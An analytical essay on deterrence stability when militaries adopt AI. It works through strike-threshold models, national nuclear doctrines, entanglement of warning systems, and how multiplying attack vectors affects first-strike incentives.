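# Deterrence stability when AI speeds up conflict and multiplies the ways to attack

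## What deterrence stability means and how it fails

Deterrence is the practice of preventing an action by making a rival expect that it will fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Nuclear powers have relied on it since the 1940s, and states also practise it with conventional forces and cyber weapons. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence, the question is whether peace between two rivals that both use it depends on doctrines that both understand, or on how many ways each can attack and how fast each can respond. A military doctrine is the set of principles a state establishes and teaches for when and how it uses force. It can make the relationship more stable only if the rival knows it and expects the state to follow it. A missile works whether or not anyone understands it, but it too can deter only by influencing what a rival thinks.

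### Threats and reassurance

A state deters by denial when it persuades a rival that an attack would not achieve its aim, for example by placing air defences around a port. It deters by punishment when it persuades the rival that the harm from retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded, for example by keeping a submarine that could destroy the attacker's cities afterwards. Denial requires the defender to block every route an attacker might take, while punishment requires only one means of retaliation that the attacker cannot stop.

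Both depend on credibility, the rival's belief that the state can and will do what it threatens. They also depend on reassurance, which is easier to forget. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that the rival has to believe it will not suffer the punishment if it holds back. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason for restraint.

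Military AI affects both halves of this bargain. It is a general-purpose technology, used for analysing intelligence, supporting commanders' decisions, autonomous weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. It may also enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Lonergan reasons that speed can make a threat of punishment more credible, because the victim has little chance of stopping an attack that arrives in seconds. The same speed weakens reassurance if nobody can call the attack off. Signalling also becomes harder, because a state can't readily display an algorithm the way it can parade a missile. Lonergan offers these as propositions for others to test.

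### The kinds of stability

Nuclear strategists borrowed the term "stability" from elementary physics, as Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). An equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. The disturbance that worried American planners was surprise attack. In 1946 Bernard Brodie argued that no victory would be worth having if the victim could retaliate in kind. William Borden argued the same year that a well-planned surprise attack on the enemy's atomic forces could decide a war. Which of them was right depended on whether the retaliatory force could survive the first blow, and it took until 1957 for a US government panel, the Gaither Committee, to establish that the American force could not be relied on to do so. The United States then kept part of its bomber fleet in the air, put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines,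 and gave up the Atlas and Titan missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive.

This work produced several overlapping terms, of which first-strike stability is the narrowest. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, defined it as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. They measured it by comparing how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. By that measure, the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s were not unduly unstable. Cutting the number of weapons did little to improve stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals. For example, a small force at a few known sites can be an easier target than a large one.

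Crisis stability is broader than first-strike stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes it as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) treats first-strike stability as the part of it that mainly concerns technical ability. The rest concerns alerts, misread signals and frightened people. Two states whose submarines were safe from attack could have first-strike stability but still lack crisis stability because neither could tell an exercise from a mobilisation. Arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force, and it can fail while the other two hold. For example, if one side builds missile defences, the other may want more missiles long before anyone thinks of using them.

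The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a use of the umbrella term "strategic stability" in a joint statement of June 1990, but Gerson's chapter in the 2013 volume finds no universally accepted definition and no agreed way of measuring it. A workable definition, close to the one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is a condition in which no side sees reason to start or escalate a war out of fear of being struck first. Under this definition, a state that weighs the consequences and attacks because it wants territory has not upset strategic stability, even though deterrence has failed.

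Governments do not always want more stability. Some Cold War analysts worried that a very stable nuclear balance would free the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe without fear of an American nuclear response. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling, while laying the foundations of the subject, was also working on how to coerce an adversary with nuclear weapons, and sent President Kennedy a paper on nuclear strategy at the height of the Berlin crisis.

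### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling used the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar to explain how fear alone could start a war. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so. Each then has a reason to fire first, based only on fear that the other will. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, Schelling (1958) asked whether such a spiral could trap two players who calculate correctly and understand their predicament.

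A simplified model shows what the fear has to overcome. Let F be the loss a state expects in a war that it starts, S the loss it expects in a war that the rival starts, and p the probability it assigns to the rival being about to strike. Peace costs nothing. If the state waits, its expected loss is p × S. If it strikes, its loss is F. Striking therefore looks better when

p × S > F, or p > F/S.

The ratio F/S is the strike threshold, the believed probability of an imminent enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. The idea comes from Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, who called it the "critical risk" and wrote it in terms of gains instead of losses. Setting S at 100 and supposing that an ambiguous warning has pushed p to 0.3, so that waiting has an expected cost of 30, gives three quite different situations:

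| What a first strike achieves | F | Strike threshold | Better choice at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys part of the rival's forces | 60 | 0.60 | Wait, by a margin of 30 |
| Destroys most of the rival's forces | 20 | 0.20 | Strike, by a margin of 10 |
| Leaves the rival able to retaliate in full | 95 | 0.95 | Wait, by a margin of 65 |

The same warning, believed to the same degree, leads to war in the second row but not in the other two. In the third row, even a leader who put the chance of attack at nine in ten would do better to wait. Ellsberg noted that if striking first is as bad as being struck, the threshold reaches 1, so a state should wait even when it is certain of an attack.

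The model also explains some advice that sounds perverse. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, once told senators that he was pleased the Soviet Union was building retaliatory forces that could survive an attack. Some of them asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy. He answered that Soviet leaders would not think of attacking unless they feared an American strike on their own forces. Safe Soviet missiles raised America's F, which made an American first strike less likely and so lowered the Soviet p.

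In Ellsberg's own example, by contrast, adding weapons weakens the deterrent. He considered a proposal to add unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe to the American deterrent. A well-planned Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them, so they would barely have raised the Soviet Union's F. But they would all have been available for an American first strike, so they would have sharply raised the Soviet S. To use invented numbers, if S rose from 100 to 150 while F stayed at 60, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

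So far p has been a given, but in a real confrontation each side's p depends on what it thinks the other will do. Schelling's analysis, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling (1980)), shows that between calculating players this mostly does not make fears build up by degrees. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, and supposed that each side had some known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. With these payoffs, a side does better to attack if the chance that the other will attack is above 0.5. If each side's chance of such an attack is 0.2, neither has enough reason to attack, each can see this about the other, and the fear stops there. If one side's chance is 0.8, the other must attack in self-defence, the first side knows it, and both attack at once.

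They can pile up in two other cases. One is nervousness, in which fear makes a person more likely to shoot without deciding to. The other is imperfect warning, which can affect even rational governments. A warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an aircraft, and at a given level of spending, guarding against the first error means accepting more of the second. A state that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it responds. That makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm, which raises the rival's p and leads the rival to lower its own standard of evidence. Each adjustment is sensible by itself, but both sides end up in more danger. They would gain by agreeing to require more evidence, but neither can observe how much the other will insist on in an emergency. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements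 in the other's alert system. He also warned that better technology does not always help, since some improvements give a state reason to set its system to respond even more readily.

### What the model leaves out

The strike threshold describes a war of fear between two parties with two choices, and each of those limits matters. A state that is losing a limited war, or whose government is about to fall, suffers some loss by waiting even if it is never struck. If that loss is 30 and S is 100, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 30/70, or about 0.43, when F is 60, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 when F is 95. Once the loss from waiting exceeds F, the state will attack even with no fear of being struck. Leaders can also take other steps, such as dispersing their forces or telephoning the other side, so "waiting" in the model has to stand for the best option other than striking.

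Third parties complicate deterrence between two states. Schelling mentioned that a mischievous third state might provoke war between two others through an act that neither could trace. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Peters (2026) argues that any two of three nuclear equals could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. Peters, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, concludes that mutual vulnerability should be abandoned. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that a force safe against one rival may not be safe against two.

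Moral restraint is also missing. A leader may refuse to kill millions of people on the basis of a probability, whatever the ratio of F to S. If the rival believes in that refusal, it affects the rival too. Schelling quoted General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, as saying that America's reluctance to strike first was a military disadvantage but helped to prevent war.

F and S are only beliefs, and they can also be mistaken. Suppose a general staff puts F at 20 when it is really 80. At p = 0.3 the government strikes, expecting to lose 20 rather than the 30 it expects to lose by waiting, and loses 80. Ellsberg listed other problems that no calculation of payoffs removes, including impulsive decisions and subordinates who act without authority. But he thought leaders would take more care to prevent them if the payoffs favoured waiting by a wide margin. He described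 his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and that seems the right way to use it.

### Where doctrine, forces, speed and attack vectors enter

Doctrine mainly affects p. A government judges whether an attack is coming partly by what it knows of its rival's principles and habits, so the same movement of bombers is less alarming from a state known to hold its fire than from one that trains to strike first. Doctrines that describe a whole relationship between states, such as mutual assured destruction, also depend on physical facts.

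The most important of those facts is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. It brings the attacker's F close to S, which pushes the threshold towards 1. This is why the debate over whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines matters so much.

Speed affects how well a government can judge p. For example, a government might put p at 0.5 in the first minute of an alarm and at 0.01 after ten minutes of checking. With a threshold of 0.6, it would wait even if it had only one minute to decide, but with a threshold of 0.2, it would wait only if it had the full ten minutes to check.

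Attack vectors, the distinct ways to do harm, can raise or lower each of the three quantities. A state that gains another way to retaliate raises its rival's F, and one that gains another way to disable its rival's retaliation lowers its own F. An intrusion into a rival's NC3 could lower the intruder's F and raise the victim's S. If the victim discovers the intrusion, its p could also rise, and it could be left unsure whether to believe its own warning screens.

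## What doctrine contributes to deterrence

### Doctrine and its neighbours

The US armed forces define doctrine as the fundamental principles that guide their actions towards national goals. Doctrine has authority, but commanders must use judgement when applying it. The US Air Force adds that the institution, rather than any one individual, approves doctrine, which sets out the institution's beliefs about the best way of doing things on the evidence so far. In 1915, the American naval officer Dudley Knox wrote that such principles let subordinates act promptly, and as the commander-in-chief would wish, without referring each decision upwards. The Navy Warfare Development Command (2001) reproduced the passage for its own officers.

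People often confuse doctrine with strategy, force posture and declaratory policy. A strategy is a plan for reaching particular goals against a particular opponent. Force posture is what weapons a state has, where it keeps them and how ready they are. Declaratory policy is what its government says in public about when it would use them. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is declaratory policy, while its missiles, bombers and early-warning sensors are part of its posture. Doctrine is what its officers have learned to do with those weapons and sensors, and a rival has to infer much of that from exercises and habits. The evidence may conflict, for example when a state promises never to strike first but keeps missiles that would be of little use unless fired first.

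In nuclear affairs, people use the word "doctrine" more loosely. India, for example, uses it for what is largely declaratory policy. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out the terms that the Indian government published in 2003. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, threatens massive retaliation against a nuclear attack, and keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use.

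### What a rival and an officer can learn from it

Pakistani or Chinese planners who believe India's doctrine know that a nuclear strike on India would bring massive retaliation, so they expect to lose more by starting a war. They also have some reason to think that India will not use nuclear weapons first. An Indian missile commander who has lost contact with Delhi knows that he is not allowed to decide for himself whether to launch. Knox wanted doctrine to free subordinates to act, but with nuclear weapons it is at least as important that they know when not to act.

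Legible restraint has an effect that a small calculation can show. Suppose a government in a crisis puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and then sees the rival's bombers dispersing to remote airfields. A rival that planned to attack would certainly disperse them, but it might also do so for safety. If h is the chance that it disperses them with no attack in mind, the government should now put the chance of an attack at

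p = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × h).

p is about 0.10 for a rival known to disperse its bombers in half of all crises, and about 0.51 for one known to do so in only one crisis in twenty. The aircraft and their movements are the same in both cases, so the difference in p comes entirely from the rival's known habit.

The difference matters only at some strike thresholds. With a threshold of 0.2, the habit determines whether the government strikes. With a threshold of 0.6 the government waits in both cases, and with a threshold of 0.05 it strikes in both. Knowing a rival's doctrine therefore helps most when a first strike would bring a real but not overwhelming advantage. If both sides have forces that can survive an attack, deterrence can hold even when they misunderstand each other rather badly.

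A state can also use a reassuring habit as cover for an attack. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked across it in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final preparations for another exercise. A rival that knows this will discount even a long record of harmless behaviour, so h is always somewhat less informative than the formula implies.

### The argument that politics comes before technology

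The argument for putting doctrine at the centre of deterrence is that a technology affects the relationship between rivals only through how states decide to use it, and that those decisions follow doctrine and politics. If so, rivals can go on expecting the same things of each other while their weapons change.

Lonergan gives good grounds for the claim about use. She finds that AI has no uniform effect on deterrence, because both deterrence and military AI take many forms. Reliable software that gives a government a more accurate picture of its rival's forces and intentions should make a war of misjudgement less likely, but software that carries out retaliation nobody can recall weakens reassurance. The same defence ministry could buy both. The aim of deterrence also varies. A government may want to stop a rival from developing a capability or only from using it, either at all times or in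 a particular crisis.

However, a technology can leave states little choice in how to use it. The first American Atlas missiles stood above ground with little protection, and their crews had to fuel them just before launch. No doctrine could have made them likely to survive a surprise attack, and the United States soon replaced them. States also do not make all the relevant choices. Lonergan points out that private firms are producing most of the advances in AI and that their interests may differ from those of the governments that rely on them.

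In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used three Cold War cases to examine whether technology drives escalation. She concluded that technology is better understood as an intervening variable, which stands between a cause and its effect. New weapons were sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient, and other factors drove it. In a talk on the same subject, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, she reported a preliminary finding that where new technology and escalation were linked, policymakers had usually created the link deliberately.

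One of her cases is MC 48, the strategy that NATO adopted in 1954. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of her article, describes how NATO threatened massive nuclear retaliation while its means of carrying it out were still rudimentary. As the weapons improved and NATO could act on the threat, its leaders grew more cautious about escalation. If better weapons made leaders threaten more, NATO's threats should have grown as its weapons improved.

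South Asian Voices finds the same pattern between India and Pakistan, though the evidence is mixed. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil sector of Kashmir. Its operational plan and political aims predated the bomb, but Pakistan might not have dared to act on them without it. The Balakot crisis of 2019 is a clearer example. India launched air strikes inside Pakistan although it did not yet have the French Rafale fighters that its prime minister later said he had missed.

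Talmadge's argument is weaker for wars driven by fear. She accepts that technology matters more for inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something deliberately without expecting the other to see it as escalatory. It matters especially when a new weapon makes striking first look advantageous, which is when the strike threshold falls. South Asian Voices adds that India and Pakistan are neighbours of unequal strength with little trust and frequent border clashes, so a modest improvement on one side can frighten the other more than it would have frightened either superpower. For example, it says Pakistan might see India's S-400 air defences and its missile submarine *Arihant* as preparation to strike first and then defend against whatever Pakistani weapons survived. A few Cold War cases, none of which ended in nuclear war, can't show how much such fears would matter elsewhere, but they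 do make it hard to believe that a new technology has an effect regardless of what governments want.

### Doctrine and mutual vulnerability

The claim that shared expectations can outlast changes in weapons usually rests on the history of mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each of two rivals could destroy the other even after being attacked. This condition seems to have owed less to a doctrine agreed between the superpowers than people often say, because the weapons came first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and was fielding missiles that could reach the United States by about 1960. Only afterwards, in the mid-1960s, did McNamara make "assured destruction" a standard for American forces, meaning the ability to destroy a set share of Soviet population and industry after absorbing an attack. Donald Brennan, a strategist who disliked the idea, added "mutual" so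 that the initials would spell MAD. Even then, the standard served more to decide how many weapons were enough than to plan their use. American war plans still targeted Soviet nuclear forces as well as industry and cities.

American thinking about how to use nuclear weapons was not settled either. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* shows a conflict within Schelling's own work. Around the time he was writing a book with Morton Halperin on how to reduce the danger of a war neither side wanted, he also wrote a 1961 paper for Kennedy on the Berlin crisis that treated nuclear weapons as a means of bargaining. He argued that the United States should be ready to explode one on Soviet territory, and that the purpose would be to show resolve and raise the shared risk rather than to destroy a particular target. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that this could escalate. If the Americans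 used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided that the real advantage lay in a full first strike.

Schelling was not alone in holding both views. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin and its allies in Europe against larger conventional forces, and it relied on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons first. A government that fully accepted its own vulnerability could not easily make that threat believable. Strategists therefore recommended what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", which deliberately left both sides unsure whether a crisis would stay under control.

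The superpowers came to share the expectation that an all-out attack would bring ruinous retaliation, but they had no common understanding of what would follow a single nuclear explosion or how far the United States would go for Berlin. By the strict test, a doctrine is settled only when rivals also know and expect it, and most American nuclear doctrine never met that test. The expectation they did share was a belief about a physical fact, and mutual understanding would not have kept it true if that fact had changed.

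Yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union chose to remain vulnerable to retaliation by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. Ideas about stability arguably supplied the reasoning. Both countries had been vulnerable before the doctrine existed, but once their leaders accepted it, they gave up some of the weapons that might have ended that vulnerability. This is the best evidence that doctrine mattered in the Cold War, though the treaty depended on the two governments being able to limit a large, visible weapon system. An algorithm for tracking submarines would be much harder to limit.

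Some scholars doubt that even mutual vulnerability restrains rivals very much, because nuclear powers kept competing for advantage long after each could destroy the other. Avey (2023), reviewing their work, replies that parts of their argument point towards restraint. Leaders who fear that a conventional war could inadvertently escalate to nuclear war have a reason to avoid the conventional war, and some nuclear states face less pressure to compete than others. On this view, some of the restraint comes from fear of losing control, which requires no agreed doctrine.

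### Different ideas of deterrence

Russian and Western strategists mean somewhat different things by deterrence. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, compares the English "deterrence", which centres on fear of a response, with the Russian *sderzhivanie*, which is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". The Russian concept includes preventive and even pre-emptive steps. It applies continuously in peace and war, and combines nuclear weapons with conventional missiles, information operations and diplomacy. Russian military writers also have a theory of "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that he freely chooses what suits Russia.

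If Russia moved short-range nuclear weapons towards a border to keep NATO out of a local war, it would regard the move as deterrence. NATO officers who think of deterrence as a threat held in reserve could take it for preparation to attack, and their p would rise. Zatsepina cites a real disagreement about Russian doctrine. Many Western analysts have assumed that Russia hopes to profit from a "yield gap", having more small nuclear weapons than the United States. The Russia specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink find no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. They think Russia expects the United States to hold back because it has less at stake in a war near Russia's borders. New small American warheads would counter a strategy based on the yield gap but do little against one based on unequal stakes.

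Zatsepina worries that AI will make such errors worse. Engineers might build one side's assumptions into software that interprets warnings or recommends responses, and leaders short of time might treat its output as objective. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about systems Russia has deployed. She also reports the opposing suggestion that AI could help leaders consider a wider range of scenarios and understand a rival's motives and red lines. She replies that this would need transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which are all scarce. Those requirements seem too strict for a government using such a tool privately. An analyst who asks software for a Russian reading of a Russian manoeuvre needs good sources and a willingness to be corrected, but not Moscow's trust. Western analysts already misread Russia without AI, so the added danger lies mainly in speed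 and misplaced confidence.

Much Chinese writing, however, shares Western concepts. Saalman finds that Chinese specialists draw heavily on Western, particularly American, work on AI and nuclear weapons. A 2018 report from a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing reasons much as Schelling or Ellsberg might have. It argues that AI could disturb relations between major powers without destroying anyone's retaliatory force, by making retaliation less credible. It also raises the concern that American systems for tracking mobile missile launchers would put leaders under pressure to strike first. But the report suggests that better reconnaissance could reassure governments that distrust each other by giving them more credible information, and that states could protect their forces by hardening missile silos or deceiving the enemy's sensors. A Chinese academic writing in 2022 similarly expected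 AI to make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely.

A shared vocabulary helps, but it has limits. These authors are scholars, and the officers who would advise China's leaders in a crisis may think differently. Lonergan notes that Washington and Beijing have had trouble agreeing even on what human control of an AI-enabled weapon means. Two governments may both understand why vulnerable missiles are dangerous and still fear each other's missiles.

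### What governments have said about AI-enabled attacks

To deter AI-enabled attacks, doctrine must give a rival some idea of how the victim would respond, and recent official texts offer little. As Saalman describes them, Chinese and American positions on AI and nuclear weapons deal mainly with keeping the weapons under human control and leave open how either government would respond to an AI-enabled attack. In two 2025 white papers, China repeated its unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Taken literally, that promise rules out a nuclear response to any non-nuclear attack, including one in which AI had disabled China's early-warning network, but it doesn't indicate how else China might respond.

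The United States published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman finds that this makes its current position harder to determine. In its AI Action Plan that year, the Trump administration acknowledged that AI systems pose new risks to national security but prioritized competitiveness over regulation.

Russia's position is deliberately vague. In its 2020 nuclear deterrence policy, Russia asserted a right to respond to non-nuclear threats that endanger the state's survival. In the 2024 version, according to Zatsepina, it aims to keep an adversary uncertain about "the scale, time and place" of retaliation. Neither provision, as she reports them, depends on the technology an attacker uses, so an AI-enabled attack could fall under them if its consequences were grave enough.

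Defining a threat by its effects is an advantage when weapons change quickly. India's reservation about biological and chemical weapons specifies the means of attack, so it does not cover an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, even if it killed as many people. A government that warned against any attack on its power grid would not have to revise the warning for each new tool. This matters more if, as *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests, newer technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons.

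Even a clear threat does not guarantee stability. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the command of its nuclear forces. But an attacker might endanger that command by accident, or a fault might look like an attack, and if North Korea followed its policy exactly, nobody would have time to check.

### Lines that are hard to observe

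A government can draw a red line only where it can tell whether a rival has crossed it. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares AI with the atomic bomb on this point. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence. Nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system has become dangerously capable, and even its developers may recognise the change only gradually. This difficulty affects threats against a rival's AI project far more than threats meant to deter an attack.

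American and Russian leaders have both deliberately cultivated uncertainty about how they would respond to aggression, which is one reason to think deterrence can work without clear lines. Soviet leaders could not be sure what the United States would do if they seized West Berlin, but everyone would have known that they had seized it. With a hidden AI capability, the uncertainty is about whether the forbidden act has happened.

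A little algebra shows why this is worse. Let G be what a state gains by crossing a line and L the loss it suffers if punished. Let d be the chance that its rival detects a real crossing, e the chance that the rival wrongly accuses it when it has complied, and r the chance that a rival who believes the line has been crossed actually carries out the punishment. The threat deters if

r × (d − e) × L > G.

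Suppose G is 20 and L is 100. If everyone can see a crossing and false accusations never happen, a threat with an even chance of being carried out still deters, because 0.5 × 1 × 100 is 50, which is more than G. If the rival is certain to punish but detects only 30 per cent of crossings and wrongly accuses a compliant state 15 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is 1 × (0.30 − 0.15) × 100, or 15. This is less than G, so the threat no longer deters. Harsher punishment could in theory restore deterrence, but it would also make every false accusation more harmful, and no punishment is harsh enough to deter if innocent states are as likely to be accused as guilty ones.

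Lonergan thinks deterrence is more likely to work against particular uses of military AI in particular situations. She draws on cyber conflict, where great powers have largely failed to deter rivals from developing and using malicious tools in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks. A victim can tell that an attack has shut down a power station even if investigators never establish how much of the attack an AI system carried out.

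## How the number of attack vectors affects stability

### What counts as a separate attack vector

A missile, a drone, a saboteur in the control room or an intrusion into its computers can shut down a power station. Each of these is an attack vector. For deterrence, two vectors are distinct if blocking one leaves the other open, regardless of the types of weapon involved. A hundred missiles at one base count as a single vector if the defender can destroy the base, and a hundred emails carrying the same malicious program count as a single vector if the defender's filter detects it. The missiles and the emails are distinct vectors because air defences do not stop malicious software.

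The same test applies to means of retaliation. An enemy who can hunt submarines still needs another way to stop bombers. But if both receive their orders through one satellite, an enemy who can disable the satellite needs to attack only that. A government therefore can't count its vectors just by listing its weapons. It also has to know which weapons depend on the same systems. Its rival's estimate matters for deterrence, and the rival may reach a different number.

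### When one success is enough and when it is not

Extra attack vectors make a target harder to defend, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an attacker can get into a country's power grid by any of n independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40 per cent for 10 routes and 92 per cent for 50. To hold the risk at 40 per cent with 50 routes, the defender would have to guard five times as many routes and cut the chance of success on each from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

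An attacker that wants to escape retaliation has to disable every one of the victim's means of retaliating. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance against each, its chance of disabling all n is 0.8^n, which is 51 per cent for three and 26 per cent for six. More vectors can therefore strengthen deterrence by punishment, even though they weaken deterrence by denial.

Both results assume that the routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that a single failure, such as the loss of the network that carries launch orders, disables all six means of retaliation. The attacker's chance of complete success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.26, or 48 per cent.

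The effect on the decision to strike first follows from the model of the strike threshold. Let S, the loss from being struck first, be 100 again. Let the attacker lose 10 in a war that it starts if it disables all retaliation, and 95 if any survives:

| Victim's means of retaliation | Chance of disabling all of them | Attacker's expected loss F | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 27 | 0.27 |
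| Three, independent | 51% | 51 | 0.51 |
| Six, independent | 26% | 73 | 0.73 |
| Six, with a 30% chance of shared failure | 48% | 54 | 0.54 |

The shared failure cancels nearly all the benefit of going from three means of retaliation to six. Adding six more that depend on the same network would lower the 48 per cent to 35 per cent, while halving the chance of a shared failure would lower it to 37 per cent with no added weapons.

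The two calculations can be combined. Suppose ten independent routes lead to the network that carries launch orders, and each gives an attacker a 3.5 per cent chance of disabling it. The chance that at least one works is the 30 per cent used above. With fifty such routes, that chance would be 83 per cent, and the chance of disabling all six means of retaliation would be 88 per cent. New vectors harm stability most when many of them lead to one system that all retaliation depends on.

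The table is based on the assumption that any surviving weapon is enough to ruin the attacker. This is reasonable for a submarine with dozens of nuclear warheads, but much less so for retaliation by cyber intrusion, which might fail or cause damage that the attacker can bear.

### Looking for new vectors

AI might also find attack vectors that nobody has thought of. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who all have ties to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, give an example from codebreaking in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). They estimate that half a dozen specialists might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. An attacker needs only one to succeed. If each candidate had one chance in 500 of working, independently of the others,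 a thousand would give an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. Candidates from the same AI model may share blind spots, which would lower that figure, and the approach suits only problems whose answers are easy to check.

Generous and colleagues advise preparing a wide range of ways to retaliate. Repairing the existing deterrent as rivals find its weaknesses would be slow, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The United States has also developed weapons that it chose not to deploy, and an enemy could not defeat these by the same means as current US forces. They think constant innovation could probably preserve an ability to respond, but acknowledge that it could start a destabilising arms race.

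The arithmetic supports having diverse attack options, but a secret option cannot raise the loss that the rival expects. If the United States reveals the option, the rival can look for a countermeasure. The rival may also suspect that a weapon able to get past its defences is meant for a first strike, and so believe it is in greater danger.

### Entanglement

The most important shared systems may be those that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton examined this sharing, known as entanglement, in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). His main example is the American early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches. They would warn Washington of a nuclear attack, but in a regional war they would also help missile defences intercept conventional missiles. China or Russia might attack the satellites simply to get its conventional missiles past those defences.

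Acton sees several ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. Washington might fear for its ability to retaliate, the familiar worry about a first strike. It might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Or it might correctly understand that the enemy's purpose was conventional and still feel pressure to act, because without the satellites it would soon be unable to limit the damage if nuclear war came later. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window. It is the hardest of these problems for the enemy to solve by explaining its intentions, because Washington already understands them.

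As with the dispersing bombers, how much Washington should infer from an attack on the satellites depends on how often an enemy would attack them without planning a nuclear strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a conventional war Washington puts the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 2 per cent. An enemy planning one would attack the satellites 90 per cent of the time, and an enemy without such a plan would attack them 30 per cent of the time to help its conventional missiles. After an attack on the satellites, Washington should raise its estimate to about 6 per cent. If the satellites served only nuclear warning, an enemy without nuclear plans would have little reason to attack them. If it did so 1 per cent of the time, Washington should raise its estimate to about 65 per cent after the same attack.

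Entanglement therefore makes each attack weaker evidence of nuclear intent, but it also makes attacks far more common. In this example, the chance of an attack rises from about 3 per cent to 31 per cent. If the systems were separate, Washington would rarely see such an attack and should take it very seriously. With shared systems, it would probably see one in many conventional wars, lose part of its warning capability each time, and have to rely on frightened officials to reason that the attack was probably conventional.

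Separating the systems is also hard. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Many other networks and sensors feed into these systems or could connect to them, and in some other nuclear states the boundary is even less clear. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries more about AI in the surrounding intelligence and conventional systems than about a machine that launches missiles, which governments can fairly easily forbid. The people making a nuclear decision might not know that AI had shaped the information they were using. SIPRI (2025) likewise concludes that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even when armed forces keep it out of nuclear weapon systems.

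AI can cause systems to fail together even when their hardware seems independent. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of periods. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same period 0.01 per cent of the time. If the same AI model interprets both sensors and is wrong about both in another 0.5 per cent of periods, simultaneous false alarms become about fifty times as common. An officer who sees the two sensors agree would then have weaker evidence of an attack than he thinks.

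### Crises that skip steps

In the 1960s the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from a diplomatic crisis at the bottom to an all-out nuclear exchange at the top. On such a ladder, a government can see the next step and has a chance to stop before taking it. Rebecca Hersman argued in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that crises between nuclear powers might no longer follow this pattern. States now compete below the level of open fighting with disinformation, cyber operations and other tools, which can affect strategic systems directly. She suggested that a crisis could therefore jump suddenly from the lowest level to the highest.

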